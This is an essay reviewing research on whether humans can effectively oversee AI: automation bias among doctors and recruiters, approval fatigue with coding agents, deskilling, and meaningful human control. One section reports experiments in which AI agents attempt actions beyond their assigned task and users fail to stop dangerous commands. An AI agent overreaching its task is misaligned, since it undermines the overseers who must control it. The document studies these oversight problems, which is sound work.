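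An earlier experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, giving them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

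In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) provide data for counting both kinds of reviewing mistake. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse.

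CORA's help clearly benefited the physicians, who reduced their errors from 215 to 128 across 736 decisions. But the published counts also imply that CORA was right in about 87.5 percent of those decisions, so accepting all its answers would have produced only 92 errors. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, a catch rate of 34 percent. In the other 644 decisions CORA was right, but the physicians still finished with a wrong answer in 67, or about 10 percent.

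Both descriptions are accurate, and which one a hospital chooses depends on what it would do without the arrangement. Chanda and colleagues drew the questions from public collections that the model may have seen in training, so CORA's lead might be smaller with real patients. Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of what a doctor learns by examining a patient.

### Where checking held up

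A trial in lung pathology had a much better result. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnostic observations with AI assistance, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120, or 2.3 percent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists harmfully adopted the AI's error in only 12 of those 120, or a tenth. Improvements outnumbered losses overall. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have got some of those cases wrong independently of the AI.

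*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes another experiment with pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. The relevant judgement was whether the percentage was above or below 25. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched from their initial judgement to the AI's only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The 38 mistakes amount to an automation bias rate of 7 percent, but the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. Time pressure did not make the experts switch to the AI's judgement more often, but when they did switch under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

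Several differences might explain why the radiologists in the mammogram study did so much worse. Their simulated AI was wrong in 30 percent of cases after a flawless start, which is close to a worst case for misplaced trust. The lung pathologists worked with a real system and its natural errors. The tumour-cell experts made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. No single experiment varied all these conditions, so it is uncertain how much each contributed.

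The difficulty of checking matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to an AI as its output became harder to verify independently. In the benefits office, a caseworker can compare a wage figure with a payslip in seconds. Checking whether the assistant missed an exception in the regulations could take an hour, so the caseworker is probably more likely to let that error through.

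### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Some errors can't be seen in any single case. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human reviewers would correct racial bias in an AI's hiring advice. The study recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform and obtained usable data from 528. Participants saw five CVs for each job: two from qualified White candidates, two from qualified candidates who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one from a plainly unqualified candidate. They had four minutes to pick three people to interview.

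Without AI advice, the participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 49 percent of the time. The rate rose to 90 percent when the simulated AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had a more moderate bias, modelled on real systems, participants followed its recommendations almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions.

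The participants were members of the public, paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and they weren't risking their own company's money. They also didn't always pay attention, and Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of 2,300 trials (15 percent) because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. More importantly, the four serious candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who took the AI's suggestion chose someone who could do the job, and that choice contained no mistake to catch. Only someone who looked at many choices together could see the discrimination.

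*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a similar test that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran on 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. A third of the participants decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

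The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either much. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they picked that person only about 55 percent of the time, hardly more often than by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

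This weak influence still changed who was chosen. The professionals somewhat favoured women when deciding alone, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. So they did not filter out the bias, despite a warning and a general reluctance to take the AI's advice. In follow-up interviews, participants said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

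Wilson's American participants obeyed the AI almost completely, while the European professionals largely ignored it. The Americans had a time limit and no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so the recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. The Europeans had stated their own preferences beforehand, and their applicants differed in education, income and interview score. How much people rely on an AI evidently depends on the situation as well as on the person. Neither trusting the AI nor distrusting it made participants good at detecting bias.

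### When a person and an AI together beat either one alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. They report the results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, which makes very different tasks comparable. A value around 0.2 is considered small and one around 0.5 medium.

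People with AI did considerably better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In over 95 percent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a caseworker does.

The average conceals a split. Where people were better than the AI at a task, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows this with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 percent accurate throughout:

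- At identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI.
- At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

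If they are right, the case for human review weakens as AI improves, for the same reason as in the benefits office. Most of the experiments predate the wide use of chatbots, but newer trials with language models fit the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In the dermatology experiment, the combination of human and AI appears to have done worse than the AI alone.

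Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and in such cases it is useful to compare people using AI with people working alone. Their comparison with the better of the person or the AI also assumes that the organisation knows which is better, and a benefits office that has never measured its assistant's error rate doesn't know.

The evidence therefore supports premise 3 if "reliably" means catching most of the errors. It does not support the stronger claim that individual checking is useless, since the lung pathologists seldom made a harmful mistake by following their AI, and people greatly improved on the AI's bird identifications.

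### Approving an agent's every step

Official figures on human involvement can mislead readers about how much checking people do. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure measures how often people take part in the work, and a person who steers an AI through a whole task can still miss every error it makes.

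The difference matters most with AI agents, which may ask for permission many times during a task. The benefits office might replace its drafting assistant with an agent that retrieves records, updates addresses, calculates payments and sends letters. If the agent asks for approval of 20 steps per claim, a caseworker who handles 15 claims a day will get 300 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a person is trying to get their own work done while also supervising the system that does it.

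Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people no longer pay close attention to what they approve.

Users could approve 97 percent of commands and still be checking carefully, if 97 percent of the commands were safe. Measuring their attention requires looking at what they do with the dangerous ones. Hyrax, a software website, reports that in Anthropic's test people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89 percent of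 the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as the session went on.

Anthropic published its comparison to explain why it was making the automatic mode standard, so it had an interest in the outcome. The classifier's value also depends on how many harmless commands it blocks, as the caseworkers' value depended on how many correct drafts they overturned. Even so, a catch rate that starts at 17 percent and falls to 5 percent is much lower than in any of the medical experiments.

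People did better in a shorter experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested what participants do when an agent tries to go beyond its task. Participants who had to approve each action let through 96 of 238 overreaching ones and stopped the rest, about 60 percent. Each judged only seven such actions, so they had little time to tire.

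The experiment also tested a possible remedy, in which participants wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do. In the initial randomised sample, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. People may find it harder to foresee a bad action than to recognise one when they see it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and Anthropic's figures fit this hypothesis. The paper suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones, forbidding some entirely, and making mistakes easy to undo, but it leaves open whether these measures would work. More encouragingly, Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed, according to Hyrax, although they approved nearly all its individual requests.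 Some of those rejections will have been matters of taste, but people were evidently reading the plans.

### What helps the individual checker

The most obvious remedy for anchoring is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. The physicians in Chanda's study did this, and when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 65 percent of the time. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison with the mammogram study, where people appeared to do much worse. Everett and colleagues tested the order more directly by giving some doctors the AI's opinion first and others second. Both orders led to better results than conventional resources, so the benefits of AI advice do not depend on showing it first.

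A caseworker who judges every claim before opening the draft saves no time, and the office probably bought the assistant to save time. The office could reserve this practice for refusals or unusually large payments, where a mistake does the most harm.

Forced pauses are an easier way to slow people down. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic points of friction", where an agent's interface would interrupt users to make them think deliberately. They base this on research showing that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Theirs is a position paper and gives no measurements of the pauses' effect. An obvious risk is that users would click through the pauses without thinking, especially if one appeared on every request.

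Explanations have helped people catch AI errors less than many designers hoped. The designers assumed that a person who sees the AI's reasons can spot a bad one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

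Explanations can even make a wrong answer more persuasive. When the physicians in Chanda's study had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the two groups depend on the physicians' own impressions, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The questions with plausible-looking citations may have been harder. The same impression of support also helped physicians accept CORA's correct answers, so removing the citations would also remove that help.

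Warnings about particular cases seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the Pakistani trial, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

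This is roughly half of the 14-point drop that faulty advice caused among the physicians in Pakistan, although comparisons between separate trials are only approximate. Three other language models, from different families, produced the ratings, so the improvement may have come largely from those models detecting the errors and showing the physicians where to look. If all the models made the same error, the light would be green and the physician might trust the wrong answer even more.

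People could also learn from experience which AI outputs to distrust, but most experiments give them no chance to. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice.

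When participants received explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30) but too uncertain to exclude zero. Feedback may make explanations useful by teaching people which kinds tend to accompany wrong answers. Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations between studies. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

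A caseworker normally gets very little feedback. In an office with 20 caseworkers, where investigators re-examine 480 claims a year, each caseworker would receive 24 verdicts. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, about 12 of the 20 would not hear of a single mistake all year. The office could provide more practice by mixing test drafts among the real ones, some with known errors and some known to be correct, and telling caseworkers afterwards how they did. It would also learn what share of errors they catch and how many correct drafts they overturn. It needs both numbers to tell whether their review reduces errors.

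## Does the ability to check survive routine use?

Premise 4 of the argument that control is lost is that routine use of AI gradually erodes people's ability to check it. This differs from a temporary lapse, such as when a tired caseworker misses an error they could catch the next day. To test the premise, researchers have to follow people for months and measure what they can do without the tool, which few have done.

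### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry is much older than AI assistants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens to the operators of industrial plants and aircraft when a machine takes over most of their work:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps whatever is left, and has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.
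2. The operator stops practising. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge that people seldom need becomes harder to recall, like a school subject they have not thought about since the exam.
3. The machine then fails, probably because something unusual has happened. The operator needs more skill than average at that moment, and has less than before.

Bainbridge also expected the problem to grow with each generation. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and were "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have those skills. Classroom teaching would not make up for this, because people develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works.

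In the benefits office, the assistant handles the simple claims and the caseworker has to spot the draft that misapplies a rare exception. Bainbridge's argument only partly applies here, because a plant operator may have only minutes to react, while a claim can wait until the caseworker has looked up the rule. A caseworker who is out of practice may therefore cope better than an operator who is, but only if they notice that there is something to look up.

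### Have experienced doctors lost skill?

*AI as Teammate* (2026) uses the word "deskilling" only for losing a skill, not for never acquiring it. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature on clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The system was on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share of these examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that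 can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before AI was introduced. Either deskilling or a group of patients with fewer adenomas could explain that.

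*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the further objection that two secondary measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weak for one of them, the average number of adenomas per examination, because it fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the main measure, and narrowly missed statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed.

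A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
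| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last. This trial had no separate control group either, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The margin of error for the experienced doctors also includes a possible fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

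Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once people stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors had probably fallen into a habit of relying on the AI and still had their skill. That would only partly reassure an office where the assistant is always on, because the habit would have no time to fade.

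Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. However, doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

### People who never acquire the skill

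Researchers have better evidence that AI can prevent people from learning a skill in the first place, because they have randomly assigned learners to work with or without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A tutoring version with guardrails largely avoided the harm.

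In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed them on skills that people need to supervise AI. The AI group was not significantly faster and scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them alone. Within the AI group, the four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39 percent, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and stronger programmers may have chosen to ask about concepts.

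In a similar experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced more accurate code but did much worse on questions about what they had just built. With the agent, novices handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so a manager who saw only the finished code could not have told which students were able to check it.

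These quizzes came straight after the task, so they show what people failed to learn in about an hour. Some of the harm found in such experiments may be temporary. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes the immediate drop in performance when people lose a tool from a lasting change in ability, which researchers can measure only by giving people new tasks after a delay.

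*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured the immediate effect of AI assistance. Participants worked on 12 fraction problems, one group with GPT-5 and a control group without it. The AI was then removed without warning, and both groups attempted three more problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and the control group 74 percent. A larger replication, which fixed a flaw in how the first experiment had excluded weak participants, found a smaller gap (71 against 77 percent). In the first experiment the AI group also skipped more problems (20 percent against 11), and nobody lost money by skipping, so some of those who skipped had presumably lost patience but could still do fractions. Liu and colleagues only raise the possibility that such effects accumulate.

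The longest study suggests that routine AI use can weaken students' unaided performance. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent, but their monthly closed-book exam scores fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores in two entrance exams fell by 18 and 24 percent, and the full loss emerged only after about two years. The students had started using AI on their own, as the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* explains, so the estimate assumes that they would otherwise have progressed like classmates who had not. That assumption might not hold if, for example, some students took up AI because they were losing interest in school.

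### Critical thinking among regular users

Checking AI output also requires a general willingness to question claims and look for evidence. Shen and Tamkin cite a survey by Gerlich in which frequent AI users had weaker critical thinking, and another by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. Neither survey can establish that AI was the cause, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. People who make less effort with AI may also still be able to make that effort without it.

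*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes closer to testing premise 4, because its task was a form of checking. For a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI system, and then judged new items alone. They were 21 percent more accurate on average with the AI's help, but by week 4 their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 percent lower than at the start. Trattner points out that no group did the same exercise without AI, so boredom with the task could also have caused the decline.

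### Does overseeing an agent degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues state premise 4 in its strongest form, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a person who supervises an AI agent has fewer chances to look for evidence and work through problems, and so gradually loses the expertise that supervision requires. They add that the agent could get worse too. Developers often train models on users' approval, and a worn-out supervisor tends to approve whatever reads fluently. Training could then favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval even more likely.

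The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also argues that a better system can weaken oversight. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and loses the instinct for noticing what a contract has left out. The article says many of today's overseers could no longer do the work unaided, but gives no data on how many.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is still running. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be difficult, but it doesn't show that supervisors get worse over the years, and the studies they cite mostly concern people who use AI for their own work. The users of Claude Code who stopped fewer dangerous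 commands as a session went on were probably tired, and may have recovered by the next morning. Testing whether supervisors get worse would require measuring how many errors the same people catch at the start and a year later, and comparing them with a similar group who kept doing the work themselves.

Even a modest decline in the ability to check could matter. When 2 percent of the benefits office's drafts were faulty, review barely reduced the year's errors, from 200 to 198. If caseworkers then caught only 40 percent of the faulty drafts instead of 50 percent, 218 errors would remain, more than the 200 there would be without review.

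### When AI improves a skill or makes it unnecessary

AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect. These learners did the work and the AI commented on it, whereas the mathematics students could have the AI do the work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who first trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors, retrospectively.

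Losing some skills also matters little. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less need to remember exact syntax, and a caseworker who can no longer do long division does claimants no harm if ordinary software does it correctly. To keep control, people need the skills that let them recognise a wrong result. A caseworker can safely forget how to phrase a refusal letter, but needs to remember which kinds of income count towards the limit.

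Premise 4 is therefore plausible for people who learn a job with AI doing most of it, but unproven for those who already know the job. An office might not notice a problem for years because its older caseworkers still catch the errors, and then find that nobody can replace them when they leave.

### Practice without the tool

The usual remedy comes from aviation. Pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and the World Economic Forum article recommends that organisations require similar practice of people who work with AI. Bainbridge had earlier proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular exercises without AI.

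Trattner cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots' rarely practised skills fade in automated cockpits, especially mental skills such as navigation and recalling procedures. These mental skills are closer to a caseworker's skills than handling the controls is. But the finding does not show how much practice would preserve them, and none of the AI studies described here tested a practice schedule.

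The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that scheduled practice without AI preserves skill. After the AI arrived, the doctors in the study still carried out nearly half of their examinations without it, far more practice than most employers would schedule. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, that practice did not prevent the loss. The rate may have fallen for some other reason, in which case the study doesn't support scheduling practice.

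Practice might work better with feedback, which Bainbridge considered essential. The benefits office could give caseworkers old claims that its investigators have already worked out from the evidence, and let them compare their answers with the investigators'. This would put no claimant at risk, whereas practising without AI on real cases can do harm. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5 percent of examinations with AI, up from 31.9 percent before they had it, so a patient examined without AI for practice might leave with a polyp that the AI would have caught.

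Someone also has to make sure that the practice happens without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, and about 25 percent still did in the next pilot after a stricter warning. Supervised tests are one way to address this. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found patterns suggesting that supervised contests that ban AI admit those who use it alongside practice and screen out those who use it instead of practising. An office could test its caseworkers in the same way once a year and offer practice to those who need it.

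All this takes time. If each of the office's 20 caseworkers decided 5 percent of their claims unaided, that would be 25 claims each and 500 in all. At an extra hour per claim, the office would lose about a third of one full-time job. The office could afford that, but caseworkers are unlikely to volunteer the hours if their manager counts finished claims. They may not want to work unaided either, since Balepur's students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less well. The employer therefore has to pay for the time. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the job. An employer that trains beginners without AI also risks losing them to a competitor that paid nothing for the training. This is a reason for professional bodies or regulators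 to require every employer in the field to provide it.

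## What would make one person's oversight meaningful?

Suppose the benefits office allows its caseworkers six minutes to check and sign each draft. They spend most of their day interviewing claimants and chasing missing documents, and their manager counts signed drafts towards a weekly target. A caseworker signs every decision and is free to change it, but a claimant who has just lost an income might still doubt that anyone really oversaw the decision. Philosophers and lawyers first argued about this kind of doubt in connection with weapons.

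### From autonomous weapons to tracking and tracing

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting "meaningful human control" over individual attacks at the centre of the debate. According to the legal website Just Security, supporters of the idea worried that nobody would be accountable for what the weapons did, that people would shift moral responsibility for killing onto the weapons, and that the weapons might get out of control on the battlefield.

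Many governments and scholars accepted the principle of meaningful human control before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that being in the loop is not enough, since an operator might only push a button by reflex whenever a light goes on.

Their theory adapts an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them from going outside to rescue a stranger may see the reason to help but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same two requirements to a whole system of people and machines, which gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

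- **Tracking.** The system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". If those reasons were different, or the facts that bear on them, the system would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

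Tracking requires more than a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies, but did so by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits assistant might similarly learn to refuse claimants with two employers, because nearly all of them earn too much. It would be right for months, until someone with two very small jobs applied. The process as a whole could still satisfy tracking if the caseworker noticed the low earnings and changed the decision.

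In a benefits office, the relevant reasons are mostly those of the legislators who decided who should qualify, rather than the caseworker's own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a distinction between reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send this draft now, and more distant ones. A system can follow the first kind perfectly and still fail the second. For example, an assistant that helps caseworkers clear the day's drafts serves their wish to finish on time, but it may work against the office's aim of paying the people who qualify.

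Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. As a result, no single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The same could easily happen in the benefits office. The supplier's engineers may know that the assistant overlooks rare exceptions and expect caseworkers to catch them. The caseworkers may know that they are responsible for what they sign but believe the assistant has already checked for exceptions.

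The two conditions do not guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over that weapon. The conditions also leave open which reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found that 17 of the publications it analysed mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking, but they did not agree on which conditions were essential. The office needs more specific criteria to judge one caseworker's oversight.

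### Four conditions, applied to the caseworker

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, and argue that a person provides it if and only if they meet four conditions:

1. **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
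2. **Epistemic access:** they know enough about their situation, including what the risk is and what would avert it.
3. **Self-control:** they can decide on any of the actions open to them and carry it out.
4. **Fitting intentions:** they want to do what the role requires.

On this account, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible, and the fourth makes a responsible person effective. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

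The caseworker can edit any draft, which seems to give them causal power unless a team leader routinely reverses their corrections. Editing would then be one of the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues warn of, which only appear to make a difference, like a stop button that does not work. Even a correction that stands changes only one claim. A caseworker who replaces an outdated earnings limit in one draft cannot stop the assistant from using the old limit in the next.

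Epistemic access takes time. In six minutes, the caseworker can check a wage figure but can't search the regulations for a missed exception, which could take an hour. The caseworker would also need to know what kinds of mistakes the assistant tends to make.

A grading study shows what overseeing AI is like without enough time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on points that the AI was likely to award unfairly given its strengths and weaknesses. The workshops were small and focused on people's experience, so they do not show which approach catches the most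 errors.

Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. If the caseworker has to check drafts between interviews, interruption may be more of a problem than boredom.

The target undermines the fourth condition. A caseworker gets credit for signing drafts but not for catching errors, so their intentions as an employee conflict with their intentions as an overseer. Extra accountability could make this worse. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave a doubtful output alone. If such a report takes 20 minutes, a caseworker who corrects a draft loses the time needed to sign more than three others.

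The employer clearly controls most of what this caseworker lacks. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Five concern the design of the system, such as whether people can intervene and whether they can understand its output, and five more concern the working environment, including time pressure, conflicting roles and the design of the job. The employer or its supplier decides all ten. The employer also provides training, one of the six personal factors. The other five personal factors belong mainly to the caseworker, though two of them, exhaustion and motivation, depend partly on the workload. The list is only illustrative, and the factors are not equally important.

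The office could afford some of this. Allowing 20 minutes instead of six for each of the 10,000 drafts would take about 2,300 extra hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs in an office with 20 caseworkers. Removing signed drafts from the target would have no direct cost, although the office might then finish fewer claims.

### Dividing oversight into layers

An employer that wants to supply these conditions has to decide who monitors what, and the framework by Gaube and colleagues is meant to help with that. They define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight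 is deliberate, an employer has to assign people to it and train them.

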